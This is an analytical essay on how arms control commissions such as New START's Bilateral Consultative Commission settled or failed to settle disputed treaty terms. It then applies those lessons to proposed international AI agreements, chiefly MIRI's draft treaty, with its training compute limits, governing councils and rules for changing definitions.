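Agreement No. 5 solved a problem with Russian inspectors' warhead counts. The inspectors could choose one deployed missile at a base and count its reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The Americans could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. On the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, the cover hid part of the front section, so the Russians needed some assurance that the Americans had fitted it correctly.

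The Americans had already shown the Russians how the cover fitted, in a demonstration at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia. Under the agreement, each later inspection had to confirm that the cover was in the same position:

1. The whole inspection team examined the measuring device to check that it matched the one from the demonstration.
2. Once the last group of inspectors had viewed the front section, the Americans measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. They did this twice while the inspectors watched.
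3. The inspectors read the two results and averaged them.
4. The average had to be within 3 centimeters of a benchmark, which was 23 centimeters for one type of cover (Type A) and 24 for the other (Type B).

Suppose the two readings were 26 and 27 centimeters, an average of 26.5. A Type B cover would pass because the average was 2.5 centimeters from its benchmark, but a Type A cover would fail by half a centimeter. The inspectors had to record the result in their report, but the agreement did not specify what happened after a failure, so Russia would presumably have raised it in the BCC.

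The Bilateral Consultative Commission's text dates the demonstration to February 7–9, 2005, five years before the two countries signed New START. This looks like a misprint, but the date is plausible because START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, was in force until December 2009 and also provided for inspections of reentry vehicles. If the date is right, the negotiators probably reused a solution from the old treaty.

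The measurement only confirmed that the cover was where both sides had already seen it. That was enough for the inspectors, and it did not count warheads or reveal anything else about what was underneath. It also had no effect on either country's totals, so neither had much reason to resist it.

### The converted launch tubes and bombers

The BCC had far more trouble with another question about Trident submarines. To get down to 800 launchers and bombers, the United States had to remove some from the count. START would have required the navy to remove a submarine's entire missile section. New START let it convert individual tubes and keep using the others, so it disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. The air force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons and kept 46 for nuclear missions, according to the Federation of American Scientists'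 *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

The Protocol required a conversion to leave the launcher or bomber "incapable of employing" ballistic missiles or nuclear weapons, and the other party had to be able to confirm this. A party could use a procedure from the Protocol or develop its own. If it developed its own, the other party could ask for a discussion and a demonstration in the BCC, but conversions could continue in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) adds that the other party had no right to reject the procedure.

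Russia objected to what the United States had done with the tubes and bombers, and also to its treatment of four missile silos:

| Removed from the US count | Number | What the United States did | Russia's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II launch tubes | 56 | Took out components and fixed a steel closure over the top | The closure could come off easily, and inspectors could not see inside |
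| B-52H bombers | 41 | Cut the nuclear arming circuits and removed the pre-arming switches | Inspectors could not confirm that the bombers were unable to launch nuclear cruise missiles |
| Missile silos | 4 | Classified them as "training silos" | The treaty had no such category |

*A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) is the source of the technical details in the first two rows. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) quotes the Russian statement containing the complaint about the silos.

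In May 2021 the Russian foreign ministry added the three figures and announced that the United States was over the limit by 101 (Euronews, 2021). The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers that March, and Russia had declared 767, according to TASS. The American total was therefore 901 by Russia's count.

Russia's complaint was mostly about what the United States might do later. The sealed tubes held no warheads, and counting the bombers would have added at most 41 to the American total of 1,357 warheads, leaving it well below the treaty's limit of 1,550. But START had counted each Trident missile as eight warheads, so the navy could have deployed up to 448 more if it had reopened all 56 tubes and had enough spare missiles.

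Russia had a good argument about the tubes. The closures may well have made them unusable, but the Protocol required a result that the other party could confirm, and the United States would not let inspectors check that the components were gone. Vaddi and Acton believe that the United States chose its method in good faith but would probably have raised the same objections in Russia's position. They also point out that the navy had used a better method when it turned four older missile submarines into cruise missile carriers. It made the tubes shorter and narrower, and Russia accepted that they could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Using that method again could probably have prevented the dispute.

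The converted bombers were a harder problem. The U.S. Air Force would not remove the attachment points for nuclear weapons because it used the same ones for conventional weapons, so inspectors could not tell from them whether a bomber might later carry nuclear weapons. Russia proposed keeping the converted bombers at bases without nuclear facilities, but the treaty did not require this and the United States refused. Vaddi and Acton took the proposal as a tacit admission that the problem had no technical solution.

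According to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), Russia told US lawmakers that it had been unable to confirm the tube conversions since 2015. TASS reported that Russia complained publicly in February 2018, the month the limits took effect, and urged Washington to settle the matter. In March 2019 its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said Russia would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States addressed its concerns. Russia later dropped this condition, and in February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the maximum it allowed, although the dispute was still unresolved.

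The Protocol's rules help explain the deadlock. The United States had already taken the tubes and bombers out of its count and did not need Russia's consent, so it had little reason to pay for further work. Russia argued that a converted item should keep counting until Russia accepted the procedure. Adopting this reading in the BCC would have let Russia block any American conversion, so the United States was unlikely to agree. A narrower deal to let inspectors look inside the tubes seems to have been possible, and the two sides were still looking for a solution in the BCC in late 2020.

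### New kinds of weapons

The second dispute was about weapons the drafters had not defined. The treaty allowed new "types" of missiles and bombers, which counted toward the limits as soon as they met the existing definitions. Article V dealt with new "kinds", meaning strategic offensive arms that met none of those definitions. If a government believed a new kind was emerging, it could raise the question in the BCC.

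This added very little, since either government could already raise anything in the BCC. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis* says that the drafters included the provision "only for emphasis", and that a government did not have to delay deploying a disputed weapon while the commission discussed it.

During the negotiations, this freedom suited the United States. Russia worried about long-range conventional weapons, and the American negotiators stated that they would not regard future non-nuclear systems as new kinds unless they met the treaty's existing definitions. Within a decade, Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both meant to carry nuclear warheads, and American officials wanted the treaty's limits to cover them.

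Russia replied that its new weapons did not meet the definitions, and it had a strong case under the treaty's text. The treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, but a cruise missile stays up by aerodynamic lift and a torpedo travels underwater. Neither is a bomber, which the treaty defined as a type of manned aircraft. However, Russia accepted that the Avangard, a hypersonic glider, would count because it rides on an intercontinental missile that the treaty already covered, and showed it to American inspectors in November 2019.

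The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* compared Russia's position on its new weapons with its complaints about the American conversions. Each government chose the interpretation that kept its own equipment out of the count. In both disputes, the treaty allowed one government to proceed while the other still objected.

In May 2019 Andrea Thompson, a US official, said experts had begun discussing the new weapons with Russia, but she did not say whether the talks were taking place in the BCC. Vaddi and Acton thought a formal discussion in the BCC would almost certainly end in "an irresolvable disagreement". They did not expect Russia to deploy the torpedo or the cruise missile before the treaty expired, which made the matter less urgent.

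For a future treaty, they proposed reversing the default, so that any new kind of strategic-range weapon would count automatically and the commission would negotiate only practical details, such as inspections. An agreed statement would give examples of weapons that count, such as nuclear-armed intercontinental cruise missiles, and weapons that are exempt, such as non-nuclear cruise missiles. Under this rule, a government could no longer keep a new weapon outside the limits just by prolonging the discussion, though governments might hesitate to accept limits on weapons that nobody has invented yet.

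### After Russia stopped attending

The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, Russia has failed since 2022 to allow American inspections or to hold BCC sessions. On February 21, 2023, almost a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. A week later it formally notified the United States and stopped sending data about its forces.

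In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC. Russia refused, citing its suspension of the treaty, so the commission could not discuss whether the suspension was legal. In a diplomatic note on March 14, the United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and maintained that Russia was still bound by the treaty.

The treaty's text favored the American position. Article XIV let a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but the treaty had no provision for suspending it. However, Russia could cite the conversion dispute as a possible material breach that justified suspension, and the BCC had never settled whether one had occurred.

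The United States then withheld its own data for March 1, and from June 1 it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers. It described these steps as countermeasures, acts that would normally break an obligation but that international law allows in response to another state's breach. The steps put some pressure on Russia but left both governments with less information.

The Protocol required the parties to hold at least two BCC sessions a year unless they agreed otherwise, and the State Department's report lists the missing sessions as a violation. The report also cites Agreement No. 6, which set the deadline for the yearly discussion of test data, to show that Russia had failed to hold that discussion as required. The BCC's work therefore still had legal force after Russia stopped attending, but it did not get the United States any test data.

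Even without the commission, Russia said it would keep to the treaty's main limits. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not go far above them in 2024. But it thought Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise but declined to discuss the American concern. Before the breakdown, the United States could have raised the concern in the BCC, compared Russia's declared totals and checked the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. The State Department acknowledged that this would not have removed all the uncertainty.

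On this evidence, the BCC and the inspections were useful mainly for keeping small doubts from becoming serious accusations. They were probably not what kept Russia from a large buildup, since there was no sign of one after they stopped. American satellites could still have detected a large buildup, and Russia may not have wanted one.

The BCC's failures were only partly due to Russia's refusal to attend. Its last published agreement dates from October 2017, more than four years before the refusals began, and its regular meetings had not settled the disputes over the converted tubes or the new weapons. The commission's discussions were confidential, so it may have made progress that outsiders cannot see.

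Different default rules could have made staying away from the BCC less attractive. If a disputed launcher had counted toward the treaty's limits until both sides agreed to remove it, the United States would have had a reason to keep negotiating. Russia would have had a reason to discuss its new weapons if they had counted from the start. But such rules would probably not have saved the BCC in 2023, because Russia was rejecting its obligations under the whole treaty and evidently accepted losing its own access to American data and bases.

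On September 22, 2025, Russia proposed that both countries observe the main limits for one year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association, and New START expired on February 5, 2026. The association's guide, last reviewed in April 2026, mentions no replacement. Seven of the eight BCC agreements ended with the treaty, as the parties had agreed. The eighth had ended in 2018, once the parties exchanged that year's data.

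The expiry also ended the conversion dispute, because the tubes and bombers no longer counted toward a treaty limit. New START no longer requires the United States to keep the 56 tubes closed. If the navy reopens them, the time and work involved will show whether the closures were as easy to remove as Russia claimed.

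## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

Three of the seven cases involved more than one unclear term, so they take up several rows in this table.

| Case | Unclear term | What it turned on | Tool | Decision rule | Bound every party? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC, 1978 | "Tested in an ABM mode" | Mostly observable test events | Agreed statement | Both parties agree | Yes | Yes, until the treaty ended in 2002 |
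| SCC, 1983–2002 | Early warning or space-tracking radar | Purpose | No new reading; the Soviet Union conceded | Both parties agree | No new reading | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 |
| | ABM systems "based on other physical principles" | Type of technology | One-sided US reinterpretation | Both parties agree, but the US did not ask | No | No; Congress limited the tests |
| | "Strategic" ballistic missile | Measured speed and range | Agreed statements | Five governments agree, then ratify or approve | No | Never took effect |
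| CFE, 1991 | Whether naval units' tanks count | Which service held them | Binding statements outside the treaty | All 22 governments agree | Yes | Mostly, until Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 |
| BWC | Scope of Article I, including use | Purpose | Additional understandings | Consensus | Yes | The reading did, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban |
| Chemical lists, 1997–2020 | "Low concentration" | Measured percentage and quantity | Conference guidelines | Consensus sought; two-thirds possible | Not fully | Partly; the US limit is still looser |
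| | Whether Schedule 1 lists Novichok agents | Chemical structure | Change to an annex | Consensus sought; two-thirds possible | Yes | Yes |
| OPCW, 2021 | "Law enforcement" | Purpose | Conference decision | Two-thirds vote | No | Russia and others reject it |
| New START | Inspection and test-data terms | Measurements | BCC agreements | Both parties agree | Yes | Until Russia stopped taking part |
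| | "Incapable of employing" missiles or nuclear weapons | Whether a conversion was reversible | None agreed | Both parties agree | No | Unsettled when the treaty expired |
| | New "kinds" of strategic arms | Whether existing definitions fit | None agreed | Both parties agree | No | Unsettled when the treaty expired |

No government took any of these disputes over wording to a court, which left the treaty bodies and direct talks between governments. According to UNIDIR (2019), governments use outside methods strikingly less often to settle weapons disputes than disputes in other fields. Several explanations could account for the different outcomes, but each fits at least one case badly.

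### Measurable terms and terms about purpose

Terms that an observer can measure should be easier to settle than terms about purpose, because the parties can bargain over a number without accusing each other of lying. The 1978 statement, the Trident missile covers and the Novichok entries fit this idea, as do the long arguments over the Krasnoyarsk radar and law enforcement.

The limit for diluted chemicals fits this pattern least well. A laboratory can measure a percentage, but the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than twelve years to agree on one because they disagreed about which factories would have to file declarations. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, meanwhile, repeatedly agreed on how to read a ban that depends on purpose. A numerical limit makes a compromise easier to write down and check, but no easier to reach.

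Parties can also disagree about the facts even when a treaty gives a number. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how the United States later accused Russia of deploying one, the 9M729. American analysts believed that Russia had tested it to a banned range from a fixed launcher. Russia apparently replied that those tests used a different missile. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range was vague, its inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States never released its evidence to Russia.

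At Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, both governments knew where the radar stood and which way it faced. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987, and Soviet representatives conceded in the SCC that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. Podvig and Woolf think this shared understanding helped end the dispute. Their comparison suggests that settling a dispute depends on whether both sides can see the relevant fact, and that a numerical limit helps only if they can.

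Precise terms also create disputes. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, warn that a detailed text invites the argument that anything it leaves out is allowed. They contrast the two- or three-page test ban treaty of 1963 with START, which was the size of a telephone book.

### Consensus and voting

Consensus might produce narrow results that last, since each party can strike out whatever it dislikes. Voting might produce broader results that the losing side rejects. The 1978 statement and the BCC's eight agreements fit the prediction about consensus.

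Of the seven cases, the Biological Weapons Convention least fits the pattern of consensus producing narrow readings. Its parties decide by consensus, but they adopted the broadest readings of all, including one that covers all future science, and later conferences kept them. Consensus produces narrow readings when a broad one would take away something a party wants to keep, but no government openly claimed a right to do anything these readings prohibited.

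The prediction about voting depends on a single case, because only the 2021 decision on chemicals for law enforcement passed over open opposition. The losing side rejected that decision, but it was narrow, covering only aerosols.

Voting still has practical advantages. The Washington think tank FDD (2021) argues that voting has made the OPCW more effective than bodies in which a few members can block decisions. It says Russia has delayed the OPCW's decisions since 2017 but has not halted its work. In the Novichok case, the mere possibility of a vote probably helped.

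Voting does not end the underlying disagreement, though. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the parties at the 2023 chemical weapons review conference still held the positions that had led to earlier votes. They could not agree on how a final document should describe Syria's violations. TASS reports that Russia's mission wants the OPCW to return to deciding by consensus.

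### When something else is at stake

Some settlements came when a government stood to lose something it valued more than its reading of the treaty. In 1991 the Soviet Union wanted the other signatories to ratify the CFE Treaty. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, it wanted new nuclear arms agreements, which the radar was blocking. UNIDIR's *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, a commentary on Podvig and Woolf's paper, adds that Moscow also wanted to prevent a US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which would have cleared the way for the Strategic Defense Initiative.

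New START fits this explanation worst. Russia tried to make the treaty's extension depend on resolving its complaints about converted launchers and bombers, but the two governments extended the treaty without resolving them. Russia apparently wanted the extension too, so its threat to withhold it was weak.

The explanation is also hard to disprove. Governments that negotiate arms control treaties nearly always want something else from each other, so a historian can find a plausible outside stake behind almost any settlement. The small technical agreements under New START probably needed none, because neither side gave up much.

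### When a government no longer wants the treaty

No commission could have kept the United States in the ABM Treaty in 2002 or Russia in New START in 2023. The CFE's consultative group kept meeting after Russia suspended the treaty, but it had little effect. It seems a commission could not have saved the INF Treaty either. Podvig and Woolf note that Russia had previously expressed reservations about it and that the Trump administration was skeptical of it.

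It is harder to say whether the two governments ignored the commission because they had given up on the treaty, or gave up on the treaty partly because years of public accusations had achieved nothing. The United States raised its concerns about the Russian missile in 2013, but the treaty's Special Verification Commission did not formally meet to discuss them until late 2016. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, counts this neglect among the reasons for the treaty's collapse, but acknowledges that nobody can know whether the commission would have saved it.

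The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst fit here as well. The governments that disagreed about definitions in the 1990s all stayed in the convention, as did those that could not agree on an article-by-article text in 2022. Wanting a treaty is evidently not enough to make a government accept a particular reading of it. The American and Russian governments also failed to settle the dispute over the Trident tubes in years when both still wanted New START.

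### Solving disputes or recording deals

Scholars disagree about how much credit the bodies deserve. Duffy and Loukiantzev regard both the SCC and the consultations under the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as productive. Chayes and Chayes argue more generally that governments usually mean to comply, and that apparent violations often come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changes that take time. If so, talking is a sensible remedy. They think all the alleged Soviet violations of arms control treaties were open to argument except the Krasnoyarsk radar.

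Chayes and Chayes also say that the simplest way to adapt a treaty without amending it is to give a treaty body the power to interpret it. The International Monetary Fund used such a power to decide that a country's borrowing could depend on its economic performance. Rioseco, in *Conferences of the Parties beyond international environmental law*, finds a similar practice under four treaties, on tobacco, cultural diversity, cluster munitions and corruption, whose conferences adopt informal decisions that spell out what the parties must do to comply. The tobacco treaty explicitly requires its conference to propose guidelines, while the cluster munitions treaty only allows its meetings to decide matters of application or implementation.

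These examples are encouraging, but accepting a tobacco guideline does not require a government to scrap a weapon, as an arms control decision might. The legal effect of conference decisions is also uncertain. In a resolution on environmental treaties, the Institute of International Law (2025), a body of legal scholars, concluded only that such decisions "may constitute evidence" of a subsequent agreement.

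On the other side, *SCC*, a 1985 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the commission could succeed only when political leaders in both countries sought a solution. Podvig and Woolf, closer to the middle, think that political commitment matters most but that technical work in a commission can give leaders more options.

Their example of the Russian RS-24 missile shows both parts of this. START barred the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required a new type to differ substantially from the old one. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile, the Topol-M, with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Inspectors would normally have needed to see functional differences, but there were none. In START's commission, the two governments agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and attach a red box to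 the front of the missile's container.

By all indications, both governments knew that the missile could count as a violation. The United States had apparently made a political decision not to pursue the matter, so the commission did not change anyone's mind, but it found a procedure that satisfied the letter of the treaty, which the US decision alone could not have done. The CFE settlement similarly divided the work between national governments and a conference.

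*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) tested the value of strong treaty bodies more systematically. It scored 19 agreements or groups of agreements since 1918 on nine features, such as whether the body had independent staff and could carry out inspections. The CFE Treaty scored 0.25 out of 9. The total score explained only about 12 percent of the variation in success (r² = 0.12). The 2015 Minsk agreements on Ukraine failed despite scoring 6.5, and the 1920 treaty on Spitsbergen succeeded with a score of 1.

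The involvement of outside states was much more closely associated with success. Eight of the nine successful agreements had it, compared with one of the other ten. Outside states may make cheating more damaging diplomatically, but they may also prefer to join agreements that are likely to work, and Lippert does not claim to show causation. The study measures success mainly by whether the parties later went to war over the agreement's subject, so it does not show whether a strong body settles definitions better. Its main result is also sensitive to the choice of cases, since leaving out the Minsk agreements and recalculating from Lippert's scores raises the 12 percent to 27 percent.

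### The selection problem

Governments' compliance records are hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare interpreting these records to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with most treaties without much enforcement because most treaties require little beyond what governments would have done anyway.

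Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. If one cheats on an agreement to cut them, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut. But as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating, so even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deeper agreements in this model need stronger enforcement, and none of the consultative commissions could provide it.

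This suggests another explanation for the seven cases, which is how much a government had to give up to accept a reading. Measuring a missile cover required almost no concession, and turning off an air defense radar required a small one. Giving up the Krasnoyarsk radar was a large concession, and Moscow made it only under heavy outside pressure. The size of the concession fits the cases somewhat better than the other explanations, but it is easy to judge a concession small after a government has made it.

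Confidentiality distorts the record further. The BCC published its eight agreements but not the proposals that failed. Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, describes studying the SCC through heavily redacted official documents that give only small glimpses of its work. Most of the failures known to outsiders are ones that a government chose to publicize. Some successes are missing too, because a dispute settled in a quiet conversation may leave no public trace. The United States never formally raised the RS-24 as a compliance concern, so a list of formal complaints would omit it.

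Seven cases would be too few to establish causes even with complete records. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so at least nine combinations have no case. The cases are also not independent, since the SCC and the OPCW account for two each, and Washington and Moscow took part in all seven. The 2021 decision was the only one adopted despite open opposition, but it also depended on a judgment about purpose and came during a wider conflict between Russia and Western governments. Any of these could explain why Russia rejected it. Separating these explanations would require something like a contested vote that passed on a measurable limit, and none of the seven cases includes one.

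## Who would interpret the terms of an international AI agreement

As of December 2026, no binding global treaty sets AI red lines, so there is no commission to interpret them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding but has a different purpose. It requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and mostly avoids setting rules for particular technologies.

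### Red lines without definitions

In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and has more than 300 prominent signatories. The organizers also describe a more modest goal for that date, a UN resolution or ministerial statement that would only start treaty negotiations. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

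The organizers do not endorse specific red lines and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". One of their examples would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It is unclear how large an improvement must be to count as significant, or whether a manager who approves a project has authorized every change an AI makes in it. The organizers want the parties to any treaty to set up an independent body to oversee it, but do not say whether this body could decide such questions.

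The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no common risk limits, so each will largely decide for itself when testing is appropriate and which incidents are serious. CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. In *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government lists it as a "diplomatic statement", which normally means a political commitment without legal force.

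Britain wants to take international AI rules to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. "Control" could mean that a person approves every important action, or only that someone can switch the system off. The G20 has no permanent staff and its declarations are not legally binding, so its members would have to find or create a body to decide which meaning applies.

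On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments would still have to decide which risks the framework covers and how much power the overseers have.

The talks on autonomous weapons are further along. On November 21, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. They will have the first chance to define an autonomous weapon and the human control it requires. The governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and without a treaty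 there may be no treaty body to interpret them.

### The definitions in MIRI's draft

The fullest draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist yet.

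A draft international AI agreement defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so if a developer exceeds the draft's limits without permission, the parties must presume it is aiming for superintelligence. An accuser would then need evidence of how much computing the developer used, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention an accuser usually needs evidence of intent.

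The main limits are numerical:

| What the draft limits | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster of AI chips | The capacity of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

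The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cluster limit was set to fit the training limits. At half of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 low-precision operations per second. An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, but it would need two years to reach 10^24, so a prohibited run would be impractical.

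Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit computing instead, which is relatively easy to define and measure. The 10^24 limit was already below the computing used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. This leaves some room for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computing. The limit on further training is stricter because anyone can download many existing models, and governments cannot recall them.

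The draft addresses some disputes about counting. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and an 8-bit operation is less work than a 16-bit one. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations and argues that two of them equal one 16-bit operation, for a total of 0.75 × 10^24. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so this run would count as 1.5 × 10^24 and be illegal.

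Other terms are less settled. The paper acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad, since it should not cover spellcheckers. It leaves a precise definition of "AI chips" to an unwritten annex. Its definition of a training run does not specify when several runs on the same model count as one, so a developer might try to stay under the 10^23 limit by splitting the work. Inspectors could still refuse to approve any part above 10^22.

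### How the council and technical body would change them

The draft creates two bodies. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy and can act only if all its members agree. The Coalition Technical Body runs the agreement from day to day under a director-general, whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. A definition could change in three ways:

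- **Technical change:** The technical body proposes new thresholds, definitions or inspection methods, and any council member can veto them.
- **Emergency change:** If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.
- **Amendment:** The council can revise the agreement itself by consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them.

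These powers go well beyond those of New START's commission, which could not change substantive obligations. MIRI's technical body could propose lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, a change that would prohibit previously legal training.

The closest match to an arms control commission is the technical body's Research Controls division. The draft restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and this division would "interpret and clarify" the categories of restricted research. Governments, researchers and companies could ask it where the boundaries lie. Every party would send a representative to the division, but the draft does not specify how the representatives would make decisions.

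The draft is also unclear about what happens if a council member stays silent. Under one article, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, but under another it can make the changes itself, subject to a veto. If China neither approved nor vetoed a new cluster limit, the United States could argue that the limit had taken effect, and China could argue that it had not. Both articles list the provisions whose definitions the technical body may change, and both lists omit the research article, even though that article gives the body power to change its definitions. A commission set up under this text might first have to interpret its own mandate.

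Under the draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining government can take it to the council. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection on its own territory. The US–Soviet commission also could not rule against either of its members. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies.

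The approval rule for training might work better than New START did if one side stopped taking part. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If China withdrew its inspectors, no such run could legally begin in any member country, including China, unless the technical body made an exception for that kind of work. Under New START, the United States could keep its converted launch tubes out of the count while the dispute continued. Still, the rule would not stop a government willing to break the agreement openly.

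### The other version of the draft

MIRI's ideas also appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The website version is undated but is probably older, because the commentary to the November 2025 agreement still mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency", which only the website version creates. The two versions have the same FLOP thresholds and cluster limit, but different institutions:

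| | November 2025 agreement | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
| Usual decision rule | Consensus | Majority |
| Body for all parties | A review conference every three years | A yearly conference with one vote per party, plus a review every three years |
| Approving runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both agree | The agency decides; no reply within 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
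| Short-notice inspections | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |
| Amendments | Consensus of the council | Any party can block one |
| Restricted research on algorithms | Work that would significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence | Any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models |

The website version resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council cannot reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting can approve it. Ten of the 15 members make a quorum, so with only ten present, six could lower the training limit for everyone, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

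The treaty would give the council this power explicitly, so an outvoted government would have a weaker legal case than Russia had after the 2021 vote on chemicals for law enforcement. But that government could still leave with a year's notice or stop cooperating, and an agreement to halt AI development would probably collapse if the United States or China did either.

The website version also makes an amendment much harder than a technical change. One small state could block an amendment, while six council members might be enough to change a threshold. Governments would therefore want to classify important changes as technical. The text reserves "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of its articles for amendments, but does not define "fundamental". A cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP looks technical, but a government could reasonably call a cut to 10^18 a new treaty, because it would outlaw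 the training of almost any useful language model.

### Whether two governments should decide

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for a small council. They think no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and that decision-making power should reflect this. With fewer governments to consult, the council can also change the rules faster. Consensus makes the limits hard to weaken, because a government under pressure from its own companies cannot loosen them alone. Scher and colleagues leave open who might join the council later, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says it will consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of these two countries.

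One objection is that this excludes nearly every other government. If every UN member joined, 191 would have no vote on the council, and an amendment would bind them without their ratification as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. Under most arms control treaties since 1972, a government could at least refuse to ratify an amendment it disliked, or vote against a decision. MIRI's draft lets the council invite selected governments to its discussions, but without a vote.

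A government that disliked a new definition would also find it hard to leave the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its monitored chip clusters. As a last resort, parties may take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in violation of the draft's terms. These include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and they can target countries that have left or never joined. Suppose the United States and China lowered the training limit and India continued a training run that the old limit had allowed. Under the draft's presumption, the parties would have to treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence, although India had no vote on the change.

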